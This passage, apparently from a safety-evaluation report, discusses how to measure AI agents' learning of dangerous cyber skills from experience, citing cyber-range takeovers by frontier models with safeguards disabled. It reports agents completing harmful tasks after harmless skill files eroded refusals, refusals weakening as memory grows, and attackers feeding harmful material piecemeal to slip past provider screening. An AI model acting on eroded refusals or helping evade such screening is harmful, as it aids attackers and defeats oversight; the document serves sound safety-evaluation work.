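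A snapshot evaluation measures only the first row, so it rates system B as twice as capable as system A. System A overtakes system B after about six episodes and reaches the threshold 33 episodes earlier. The snapshot therefore gives the wrong ranking for anyone who intends to use the systems for longer than a short trial.

### How uncertain the crossing point is

Real data would give a range of plausible rates rather than exactly 0.05. If the results for system A are compatible with any rate from 0.03 to 0.08, it crosses the threshold after 23 episodes at the lowest rate and nine at the highest. The best estimate of 14 is closer to nine than to 23 because the number of episodes is proportional to 1/k.

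The ceiling can matter even more. With a rate of 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.40, system A needs about 36 episodes to reach the threshold. If the ceiling is below 0.35, it never reaches the threshold. The interval for the number of episodes needed may therefore have no upper end, as in "nine or more, and possibly never". The estimate is still worth reporting because someone setting a date for new safeguards mainly needs the lower end, which the data may constrain reasonably well.

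To calculate such intervals, the evaluator can fit the curve to many learning runs, each starting with an empty memory. The evaluator then draws a new sample of the same size from those runs, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. A thousand such samples give a thousand estimates of each quantity, and the range containing the middle 95% of them is an approximate interval. The evaluator has to sample complete runs because the episodes within a run all depend on the same memory.

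### Gradual curves and sudden jumps

The exponential curve is only an assumption, and other shapes can fit the same early scores. In a power-law curve, progress is quick at first and then slows down more and more, because each episode closes a smaller share of the remaining gap than the one before. One version is:

p(n) = c − (c − p₀)(1 + n)^(−b)

With a starting level of 0.10, a ceiling of 0.60 and b = 0.21, this curve reaches almost the same score as system A after ten episodes, about 0.30. But it doesn't cross the threshold until roughly episode 27, while system A crosses it at episode 14. Halfway through those ten episodes, the two curves differ by less than 0.05. An evaluator with only 20 runs probably couldn't tell them apart, since the standard error of a success rate of 0.25 would be about 0.10.

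Learning can also happen in steps. An agent may fail until it discovers how a permission system works, then succeed most of the time. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. It instead found a "more binary-like pattern", in which leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. In a maze game, Astra first wrote a program for navigation, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, which suggests a series of steps. In SEA-Eval, Claude Code's token use fell by 63% on the second attempt and hardly changed on the third.

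Averaging can turn sudden jumps in individual copies' success rates into a smooth curve. Suppose every copy of a system succeeds 10% of the time until it makes a key discovery, and 60% of the time afterwards. If each episode gives a copy that hasn't made the discovery a 4.9% chance of making it, the average over many copies follows system A's curve exactly. After 14 episodes, the average success rate is about 35%, but no copy succeeds at that rate, because about half still succeed 10% of the time and the rest succeed 60% of the time.

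This changes the safety conclusion. If all copies improve gradually, none reaches the threshold before the fourteenth episode, whereas if they improve in jumps, about 49 out of every 1,000 pass it after a single episode. A small test could easily miss this. With three runs of ten episodes each, there is a 22% chance that no copy makes the discovery. Evaluators should plot every run separately and report how many episodes it takes for the first 5% of runs to cross the threshold, as well as the typical number.

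### Why short runs say little about the ceiling

Early in an exponential curve, the score rises by about k × (c − p₀) per episode, where k is the learning rate, c is the ceiling and p₀ is the starting score. A short run can measure this product, but different combinations of rate and ceiling can produce the same value, so a slow learner with a high ceiling can look almost identical to a fast learner with a low one.

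The three curves below all start at 0.10 and initially rise by 0.025 per episode. The middle one is system A.

| Episodes completed | Ceiling 0.30, rate 0.125 | Ceiling 0.60, rate 0.05 | Ceiling 0.90, rate 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

After five episodes, the lowest and highest scores differ by only about 0.02. With 20 runs, the standard error would be about four times this difference. After 50 episodes, one system has stopped improving well below the threshold, while another succeeds nearly three-quarters of the time. SEA-Eval's series are only five tasks long, so they can show token use starting to fall but give little indication of where it would level off.

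An exponential curve covers 95% of the distance to its ceiling after about 3/k episodes, which is 60 episodes for system A and 300 for system B. Slow learners therefore need the longest tests, even though their scores look the least alarming. Where such a test is too expensive, the score of a copy that is told the hidden rules at the start gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. However, an agent that learns for long enough might find a better method than the one the evaluator described.

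### What to report

A report on learning speed needs four estimates, each with an interval. The figures below show what an evaluator might publish for system A. The intervals here are invented, but an evaluator would compute them by refitting the curve to resampled runs.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level (p₀) | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.15 | Repeated attempts with an empty memory |
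| Rate (k), per episode | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.08 | A curve fitted to complete learning runs |
| Ceiling (c) | 0.60 | 0.33 to 0.85 | Runs long enough to level off, checked against a copy that knows the rules |
| Episodes to a success rate of 0.35 | 14 | 9 to never | The same fitted curves, each solved for the threshold |

The evaluator should calculate each value in the last interval using the rate and ceiling from the same fitted curve. Combining the most extreme rate with the most extreme ceiling would exaggerate the uncertainty, because fits with a higher ceiling usually have a lower rate.

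The table should also state the unit of experience, which learning channels were on, the shape of the curve, and the number and length of the runs. If scores are still rising when the test ends, the evaluator should write "not identified" for the ceiling and report the highest level the system reached.

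## Separating learning from extra computing and repeated attempts

An agent that breaks into a test network on its tenth attempt may have worked out how the network operates, or it may have had the same chance of success each time and needed several tries. Similarly, an agent that succeeds after 80 million tokens may have built on its early discoveries, or the task may take that many tokens. Fitting a learning curve to such results would treat all of the improvement as learning.

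### Ten tries at 10%

Suppose a system without memory has a 10% chance of completing a task on each independent try. The chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the system has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Now suppose a copy with a notes folder makes ten tries in a row and succeeds at least once in 60% of such series. This result isn't evidence of learning, even though 60% is much higher than 10%, because ten fresh starts would produce at least one success slightly more often.

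The fair comparison for a system that learns across attempts is one that gets the same number of attempts but remembers nothing. *MemRL* (2026), which presents an agent that learns from stored experience, includes this baseline. Researchers call the baseline's score pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds.

Evaluators should measure this baseline directly, because calculating it from the average success rate can give the wrong answer. Suppose the system has a 20% chance of completing each task in one half of the set and never completes any task in the other half. Its average success rate is still 10%, but ten independent attempts at each task would now solve only about 45% of the tasks. An agent with memory that solved 60% must have completed some tasks that the system would never solve from a fresh start, which is good evidence of learning.

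Uneven difficulty also lowers the success rate on each successive try. Among the tasks still unsolved, the memoryless system's success rate falls from 10% on the first try to about 6% on the fifth, because the easier tasks have dropped out. An agent with memory whose rate stays at 10% is therefore improving.

An agent that clearly outperforms independent attempts may still have learned very little. If a lock has ten possible codes, a system that guesses at random has a 65% chance of opening it within ten guesses, while one that writes down the failed codes and avoids them is certain to open it. But on the next lock, the system that keeps notes still has only a 10% chance of being right on its first guess.

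### How far extra tokens go in cyber tests

AISI's cyber tests provide the best evidence of what extra computing can do in a dangerous domain. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's joint study with Irregular, found that recent models productively used 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate.

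AISI's *More compute, more capability* relates these budgets to task length. For 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, it plots the fewest tokens any agent needed against the time a skilled person would take. The relationship is a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Individual tasks vary considerably around the trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

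Larger token budgets greatly increase measured ability. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take humans about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed at the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. An evaluator who raised the budget this much between two tests could find a sevenfold increase in task length even if the system had learned nothing.

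### The cyber ranges

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* applies the same idea to multi-step attacks on cyber ranges. Seven models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Newer models also did better on the same budget. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps of the company attack and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. The best single run reached step 22.

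The first complete run of The Last Ones came in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the range in three of ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

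No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for a model that could take over the whole network with more tokens. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of seeing a completion. If the first version's true success rate was three in ten, five independent runs would have given an 83% chance of at least one complete takeover.

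Newer models have since solved a much harder range, a simulated network with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12.

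Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours and cost only $168. The cyber range had automated protection but no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The agents evidently learned during these runs. According to AISI's technical report, they formed hypotheses, tested them, combined what they had learned across systems, and built their own tools. A perfect success rate on one network doesn't show whether any of this would help an agent in a second network. The rate also can't rise any further, so more learning on Zero Energy would appear only as fewer tokens or hours used.

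### Feedback helps both search and learning

AISI finds that extra computing seems to help most where agents can check their own work, as in coding, cybersecurity and mathematics. An agent that runs an attack on a test machine can see whether it worked, so it can try 50 attacks and keep one that succeeds. Each extra attempt improves its chances. An agent giving medical advice can also write 50 answers, but it has no dependable way to choose between them, and with more thought it may replace a good answer with a worse one.

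In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) directly tested the effect of feedback by letting six models resubmit answers on five harmless benchmarks. In one condition, they told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other, they told it only that its answer had been saved.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a computer's command line, feedback did not significantly change whether they eventually succeeded. One plausible reason is that they could already test much of their work themselves. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added only about 0.3 points.

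The feedback that helps an agent search also makes learning possible. An error message that rules out one candidate also contains information about the target, which the agent can save for next time. Search and learning are therefore likely to be strong in the same domains. In cybersecurity especially, a rising score could come from either.

To separate learning from search, an evaluator should give every condition the same feedback and vary only what the agent keeps. Withholding feedback doesn't separate them, because it hampers both.

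### Can experience beat a fresh start?

McFadyen and colleagues also compared two ways of spending the same number of tokens. One was a single long attempt, and the other was ten independent attempts, each a tenth as long, which counted as a success if any of them succeeded. These are the average success rates at the largest budgets:

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
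| HealthBench (medicine) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 67.3% | 70.1% |

The short attempts did better on every benchmark, but this doesn't show that earlier work in a long attempt was useless. On the last three benchmarks, where agents had tools, splitting the budget helped only near the top of the range, such as when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models also tended to gain less from splitting, and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten attempts on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench. The large difference on HealthBench depends on somebody being able to pick out the good answer among ten, which a user often can't do.

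Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, provide a general yardstick for such comparisons. They rate solutions on the Elo scale used for chess players, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose one group contains *n* independent attempts of equal quality and another contains *m*. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the odds that the best one comes from the first group are *n* to *m*. The first group's lead is therefore:

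lead = 400 × log₁₀(*n*/*m*)

Making ten times as many attempts adds 400 points to an agent's rating through luck alone, whatever the task. If the rating rises faster than this during a long session, the agent's earlier work is helping. If it rises more slowly, the agent would do better to use further tokens for new attempts.

Liu and colleagues gave four agent systems up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 harmless problems with no known best solution. Several systems improved faster than the yardstick at first, but all had fallen below it by the largest budgets. On a shape-packing problem, the agent Kimi Code fell below it after 38 million tokens. Splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones. The agent's earlier work therefore helped it for a while and then held it back. Liu and colleagues suggest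 that an agent commits to an approach early and finds it increasingly hard to abandon.

In *EdgeBench* (2026), one continuous 12-hour run by Claude Opus 4.8 stayed ahead of the best of six separate two-hour attempts. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but the two are compatible if 12 hours is too short for Opus 4.8 to reach the point where continuing a session is no longer worthwhile, or if two hours is too short for a good attempt. In both studies, the agent kept working on the same problem, so they show that experience can beat fresh starts within a task, but not that it helps with the next task.

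### A design with equal total tokens

An evaluator can separate these effects by giving three conditions the same number of tokens for practice and then testing all three on a new task. The evaluator could use the fictional company with an invented permission system, outlined earlier, with one layout for practice and another for the test.

| Condition | Practice with 100 million tokens | What the agent takes to the new network |
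|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | Ten attempts of 10 million, with everything wiped after each | Nothing |
| One long attempt | A single attempt of up to 100 million | Its final context and files |
| Successive attempts with memory | Ten attempts of 10 million, with notes kept | Its notes |

If an agent succeeds early, the evaluator resets the network and lets the agent continue until it has used its budget. Each agent then makes one attempt at the new network with 10 million tokens, so repeated attempts can't explain a difference between conditions. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents doing AI research, similarly compares one new solution produced with experience against one produced without it.

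The evaluator could also test each agent with its memory frozen at several points during practice, as in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) and *MetaExp* (2026).

Here are three invented sets of results. The practice columns give the chance of at least one success within the budget, and the other columns give the success rate on the new network.

| What happened | Practice: independent | Practice: long | Practice: with memory | New: independent | New: long | New: with memory |
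|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only more tries | 65% | 65% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Learned facts about one network | 65% | 85% | 95% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Learned a reusable skill | 65% | 80% | 85% | 10% | 25% | 40% |

On a new network, the second agent with memory does no better than an agent that has never practised, even though it looks like the best learner from the practice results alone.

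The comparison can be misleading unless the budget includes the tokens an agent spends on reading, writing and reorganising its notes. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) compares memory methods with a budget of 6 million tokens each, but doesn't specify how many go to building the memory and how many to solving the tasks. A reader therefore can't tell how many tokens someone would need to solve the tasks if they received the same memory ready-made.

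If the test environment isn't fully reset after every attempt, an agent could complete a 32-step attack by resuming each time from the last machine it broke into. Its success would then come from saved progress rather than learning.

The length of each attempt also affects the comparison. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens at The Last Ones would probably all fail, so almost any form of memory would look good beside them. The evaluator should try several ways of dividing the budget into attempts and use the best as the baseline. Irregular's cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, can help. It falls as attempts get longer, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The length with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice.

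Finally, the evaluator should give the unpractised agent larger token budgets on the new network. If it needs 60 million tokens to match the 40% that the experienced agent achieves with 10 million, experience had the same effect as a sixfold increase in computing. If it never reaches 40%, no token budget in the tested range made up for its lack of experience.

The cost is manageable. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the higher price, twenty practice runs in each of the three conditions would cost about $5,100, and the final attempts would add about $500. At the success rates in the last row of the table, 20 runs would produce about two successes without experience and eight with memory. A sample of that size can detect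 a large effect but not a small one.

### Does the cause matter to the victim?

A hospital that loses its records to an attack suffers the same harm whether the attacker's agent learned from experience or made 50 blind attempts. The distinction therefore doesn't matter when judging whether a system can cause a particular harm. For that purpose, an evaluator should count a success however it came about, and should allow as many tokens and attempts as a real attacker could afford. At the prices above, that is a lot, and an attacker could also pay to adapt the system.

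The cause of the first success does affect how much computing later successes take. Suppose that an agent needs 50 million tokens of search to break into each target, but that 100 million tokens of practice would reduce this to 10 million. Practice would raise the total for a single target from 50 million to 110 million tokens, but it would lower the total for three or more targets. For 20 targets, the attacker would need 300 million tokens instead of a billion.

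Experience can also spread between agents. An operator can copy one agent's notes to a thousand others, whereas one agent's blind search does not improve the next agent's odds. *Synergy* (2026) asks whether experience is tied to the agent that gained it or can give a new agent a head start. There is some evidence from harmless tasks that it can help a new agent. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skill memory its system builds transfers across tasks and models.

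An agent can also learn through trial and error. If it finds a flaw in widely used software after thousands of blind attempts, the resulting attack may work on every machine that runs the software, and an agent that saves the attack has learned something. Evaluators therefore have to judge learning by how well the agent does on a new task rather than by how methodical it looked during practice.

The cause also determines which safeguard would work. If the ability comes from an agent's notes, wiping them returns the agent to its starting level, a fall from 40% to 10% in the last row of the table. Wiping the notes would not help if the agent succeeded through repeated tries, so the operator would have to limit tokens or attempts, or watch for users whose agents keep failing at the same target.

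## Testing what ordinary users and attackers could teach the system

An agent can end up with a dangerous skill in its notes without anyone intending it. An agent that reviews and patches a company's code all day may also get better at breaking into software. The imaginary CodeBot learned about exploits by accident, from legitimate users. A criminal group can also teach an agent the same skill deliberately. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an attacker who uses a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions to change what a system will refuse or what it is good at.

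Ordinary users don't choose tasks to teach the agent, so evaluators testing for accidental learning need to sample typical work and estimate how often it produces a dangerous skill. Attackers choose the most instructive tasks available, so a test of deliberate teaching should look for the largest gain possible within a realistic budget. Attackers could also benefit from accidental learning if customers share a memory store, because an attacker's agent could read lessons that other customers' agents learned from legitimate security work.

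### A transfer test for ordinary work

A transfer test measures whether practice at one kind of task improves performance at another. The evaluator gives an agent a long run of legitimate work, such as reviewing and patching code, and lets it keep notes. The evaluator then freezes its memory and tests it on a dangerous skill that it has never practised. A copy of the agent without this experience takes the same test with the same tools and token limit.

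A third copy should first do an equally long run of work unrelated to security, such as writing documentation. Otherwise, the evaluator can't tell whether the security work changed the results or whether any long history would have done so. Programs from the practice run should not reappear in the test.

Testing the dangerous skill in stages shows how far a gain extends. *CyberDualEval* (2026) takes 430 tasks from vulnerable software and splits each into three stages. The model explains the flaw, demonstrates it with a proof of concept (for example, by making the program crash), and turns it into a working exploit. Here are some invented results from a transfer test with these stages:

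| Experience before the test | Explains the flaw | Demonstrates it | Produces a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Documentation | 50% | 31% | 10% |
| Code review and patching | 70% | 40% | 11% |

In this example, code review has made the agent much better at explaining flaws but hardly any better at exploiting them. If the last figure were 20%, ordinary work would have doubled the agent's success rate at the most dangerous stage. An evaluator would need about 200 attempts in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, and more if many of the attempts relied on the same memory.

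Nobody appears to have published this test. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* They gave agents skill files built only from harmless tasks and measured how the agents handled harmful requests with and without the files. Across five models and three benchmarks, the files raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points on average. The share of harmful requests the agents completed also rose, from about 25% to 31%.

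Much of that rise may reflect willingness rather than ability. One agent asked to microwave a phone refused when it lacked the skill files but did it when it had them, even though it recognised the danger. On average, the files raised the share of runs with at least one unsafe action from 43% to 53%, but the share of those runs that completed the harmful task was about 59% with or without the files. Household tasks in a simulator account for about two-thirds of the rise in completed harm. On AgentHarm, which tests multi-step work with online tools, the rise was only 2.4 points.

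A longer period of practice gives slight evidence that ability grew too. Unsafe actions rose by 4.9 points and completed harmful tasks by 5.4 over 100 rounds of refining the skill files with feedback from harmless tasks. If only willingness had grown, completions would probably have risen less than unsafe actions. A transfer test that measures ability alone needs neutral stand-in tasks that an agent has no reason to refuse, especially since *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that refusals can weaken as an agent accumulates memory.

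### Which kinds of work are likely to transfer?

Experience from defensive work can help with later defensive work. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested five skill files for security review before and after refinement. Across 2,000 runs on 100 newly collected flaws, the share of fully correct detections rose from 6.05% to 11.20% after refinement. Attackers also need to find flaws, so part of this skill is useful to them. But the success rate was still low, and the experiment did not measure whether the agents could exploit the flaws they found.

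Training on general programming improves security skills less reliably. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares related models and finds that the effect of extra coding training on security puzzles ranged from a substantial loss to a clear improvement, depending on whether the training data taught the kind of security reasoning the puzzles required. An evaluator should therefore run separate transfer tests for general programming, code review and patching, since an average over all software work could hide a large gain from one of them.

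### An attacker with a fixed budget

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) laid the groundwork for testing deliberate teaching in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, where they studied how much an attacker could improve an agent with a fixed amount of computing. The attacker gets no help from experts or a stronger model, so any improvement has to come from the agent's own attempts and the feedback on them. Otherwise, it would be unclear how much of the danger came from the model and how much from its teacher.

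The attacker can use the computing budget before or during an attack. Adaptation computing improves the agent beforehand, for example by training the model on its own past successes, and the resulting skills generally carry over to other targets. Deployment computing is used during the attack, for example to make extra attempts, and mainly helps with the current target.

The best way to divide the budget depends on whether the attacker can retry freely. Someone studying a copied program can start again as often as they like, but a live website may lock out an attacker after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues call the website a stateful environment because it keeps a record of past actions. This term is unrelated to stateful runs. In a stateful environment, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand on practice material and may get only one serious attempt.

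Wei and colleagues tested an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on 36 security puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The unmodified agent solved 58% of them on a single attempt. With less than $36 of computing (eight hours on an H100 graphics processor), the researchers improved its performance by more than 40%, which implies a success rate above about 81%. The largest gain came from letting the agent revise its own prompt after each failure.

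Some of that gain came from extra attempts, since the baseline allowed only one. Revising the prompt also worked better than retrying with the same one, so the agent learned something from its failures, but those lessons were specific to each puzzle. Another part of the study provides better evidence of a reusable skill. Training the model on just 33 of its own successful attempts improved its results on unseen puzzles from the same competition. Doubling the length of training made its attempts more alike, so retrying helped less.

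This kind of preparation used a lot of computing for the improvement it gave. Wei and colleagues conclude that, on a small budget, the main risk comes from work during the attack, which usually requires free retries. The model and the puzzles are both easy to surpass today, so the 40% figure is weak evidence about current systems. The study still shows that testing an unmodified agent can miss a large improvement that almost anyone could afford.

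### Follow-up studies from 2026

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* cites the 40% result as evidence that static tests underestimate real risk, and adds AI defenders that respond during an attack. Other researchers have studied learning by the attacking agent.

In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that revises its own instructions, tools and skill files after failing, while the model's weights stay fixed. The tasks included exploiting real software flaws in controlled environments. Across four open models and four sets of tasks, an agent that did not revise itself solved an average of 29.5% of targets within 16 attempts. The self-revising agent solved 43.0% within the same limit and used 17.5% fewer tokens, so extra attempts or computing cannot explain the difference.

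Each set of revisions was for a single target, and Fan and colleagues did not study whether those revisions helped with the next one. They did test the memory system ACE, which keeps one playbook of lessons for many targets. When each was allowed four attempts, ACE solved on average about two percentage points fewer targets than the unchanged agent.

*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found more evidence of transfer. Its agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked one by one through a large benchmark of real software flaws. Their success rate levelled off early when they had no memory or only a fixed set of expert notes, but kept rising when they could add lessons from each task. Among these agents, those that started with an empty memory gradually narrowed the gap with those that started with expert notes. This is one of the few published learning curves for offensive tasks, but it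 averages over 100 tasks at a time, so it can't show how quickly the first gains appeared.

He and colleagues also removed the agents' memory entirely, which lowered success rates by 9.1, 20.0 and 8.9 percentage points on three sets of exploitation tasks. These figures overstate the value of experience because the agents also lost the expert notes.

The two studies may have produced conflicting results because they used different memory systems. ACE gave the agent a general playbook, while the system built by He and colleagues retrieved the few entries most relevant to the current task. A test of deliberate teaching should therefore include several kinds of memory.

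### Knowledge left out of the training data

Some developers try to keep a model from learning about hazardous subjects by removing relevant documents from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dual-use biology, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

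Further training did not easily undo the filtering, even after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. Training the models on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, which is reassuring about the risk of accidental relearning through weight updates, at least for small models.

Putting information in the context window was a much easier way around the filter. The filtered models performed well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage that contained the answer. A memory folder could supply such passages in every session. But each question needed only one passage, whereas an agent on a real project would have to combine and apply many facts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a filtered model can build up expertise from a folder of hazardous facts.

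*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an online essay, argues that an attacker may be able to teach something harmful to an agent that learns after release. The attacker could feed in the material piece by piece, so that no single piece looks suspicious to a provider screening what users send. This would be harder to catch than misuse of a fine-tuning service, where the provider can screen the whole dataset at once.

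The essay also offers a partial solution for agents that store what they learn as text. The provider can screen the memory as well as the incoming messages, and the pieces may be easier to recognise once they are together. This works only if the provider controls the memory. It may also do little about accidental learning, because the skill files that Zhang and colleagues used contained no harmful instructions.

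An evaluator can study piecemeal teaching without hazardous material by inventing a technical subject, scattering its facts across many sessions of ordinary work, and then setting a problem that requires combining them. For comparison, one copy of the system gets all the facts at once and another gets none. The provider can also add the invented subject to its memory screen's list of forbidden topics and run the screen on the system's notes to see how many facts accumulate before the screen raises an alarm.

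### Choosing an adaptation budget

A test of deliberate teaching should specify who the attacker is, how much they can spend and which learning channels they control. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes one plausible attacker, a technically skilled criminal limited mainly by a shortage of human labour. The criminal can use the best agents through an API or run models locally, and wants to maximise total profit across many victims rather than damage to a single one.

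For such an attacker, the most that adaptation could be worth is:

number of targets × rise in success rate × profit per success

Suppose a group plans to attack 10,000 small businesses, expects to make $2,000 from each success, and can raise its success rate from 1% to 1.5% by training its agent. The improvement would earn the group another $100,000, more than 2,700 times the budget in the study by Wei and colleagues. Even spending that much on training would add only $10 to the cost of each attack.

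The rise in the success rate depends on the budget, so the evaluator has to test several amounts, such as $100, $1,000 and $10,000. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number and length of attempts until performance stops improving, and publishing evidence that it has stopped. This could be expensive. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) finds that success on offensive puzzles rises steadily with spending, while the strongest models come close to their best performance on defensive investigations within about 20 tool calls. A budget that is large enough for a defensive test may therefore be too small for an offensive one.

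The attacker's access determines which channels the budget can buy:

| Attacker | Main limit on spending | Channels under the attacker's control |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a chatbot | The product's usage limits | Conversations and the product's memory |
| Criminal group using an API | Expected profit | Its own notes, skill files and tools |
| Criminal group with an open-weight model | Expected profit | All of these, plus the weights |
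| State agency | The strategic value of the target | All of these, including the weights of any model it has stolen |

Skilled attackers would also help their agents, but the rule against outside help excludes this from the test. An evaluator could run a second test in which an expert coaches the agent for a fixed number of hours, and report the result separately. The report should distinguish spending on adaptation from spending on the attack.

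### Do fine-tuning tests already put a limit on the risk?

A developer can fine-tune a model on dangerous material before release and test what it can do. Fine-tuning teaches dangerous skills far more directly than ordinary use would. If the model still falls short of a capability threshold, ordinary use such as months of code review seems unlikely to bring it past that threshold. By this reasoning, tests of later learning are mostly unnecessary.

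Pacchiardi and colleagues respond to a similar objection by pointing out that current tests ignore how a particular system will be used. This is a good reason to doubt that fine-tuning can show how likely a dangerous outcome is, but fine-tuning could still reveal the worst case.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning tests can miss the worst case. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained held up against extensive fine-tuning but could use hazardous information supplied in their context, and no defence in the study withstood both attacks together. Testing these models only by fine-tuning would therefore have underestimated them. In the study by Wei and colleagues, revising the prompt improved the agent more than retraining the model did on the same small budget. The comparisons in *Feyospace-v1* show that extra training can even make a model worse at security puzzles. Most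 of this evidence comes from small or old models, and a leading developer with expert data might fine-tune more effectively. Even so, a developer needs to show that its fine-tuning test reveals the worst case before relying on it.

An evaluation could compare four copies of a model on the same unseen tasks: the original, a fine-tuned copy, a copy with a large store of experience, and a copy with both. If neither copy with experience outperformed the copy that was only fine-tuned, across many different histories of experience, fine-tuning could serve as a cheaper substitute for long learning tests on similar systems. If the copy with both did much better, the fine-tuning test would have underestimated the model's maximum capability. For an open-weight model, the copy with both is the most realistic, because an attacker can download the weights, fine-tune the model, and then let it learn.

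## Checking whether a measured learning curve can be trusted

If a copy of a model with months of stored experience does no better on a dangerous task than a fresh copy, the model may not pick up dangerous skills through use. But it's also possible that the agent software never showed the model its notes, or that the test ended just before scores began to rise. A rising curve can mislead too, because an agent's scores also improve if it finds the answer key.

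### Notes that never reach the work

Stored experience helps only if the agent writes something useful, the right note reaches the model, and the model acts on it. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, looked at these steps separately. They built a long series of office and AI research tasks in which the agent gets one attempt at each task and one piece of feedback. For some of the research tests, one model did the tasks and another turned the experience into skill files:

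| Model doing the tasks | Model writing the skill files | How often the agent read them | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | Not applicable | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.04% | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.2 | 0.51% | 56.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | None | Not applicable | 81.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7% | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 80.0% | 87.5 |

The skill files that GLM-5.2 wrote for Qwen barely improved Qwen's score, but they did help GLM-5.2. When Tan and colleagues pasted them into GLM-5.2's own prompt, it scored 86.8, against 81.1 without them. An evaluator who tested only Qwen might therefore wrongly conclude that the experience contained nothing worth learning.

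It is less clear whether Qwen would have followed the skills. When both models received the same skill, GLM-5.2 averaged 91.4 and Qwen 63.0 on the 83 tasks that both completed. General ability probably explains most of this difference, because GLM-5.2 led by 25 points without any skills. Tan and colleagues instead take the difference as evidence that reading a skill is not enough. A cleaner test would compare Qwen with and without the skills in its prompt.

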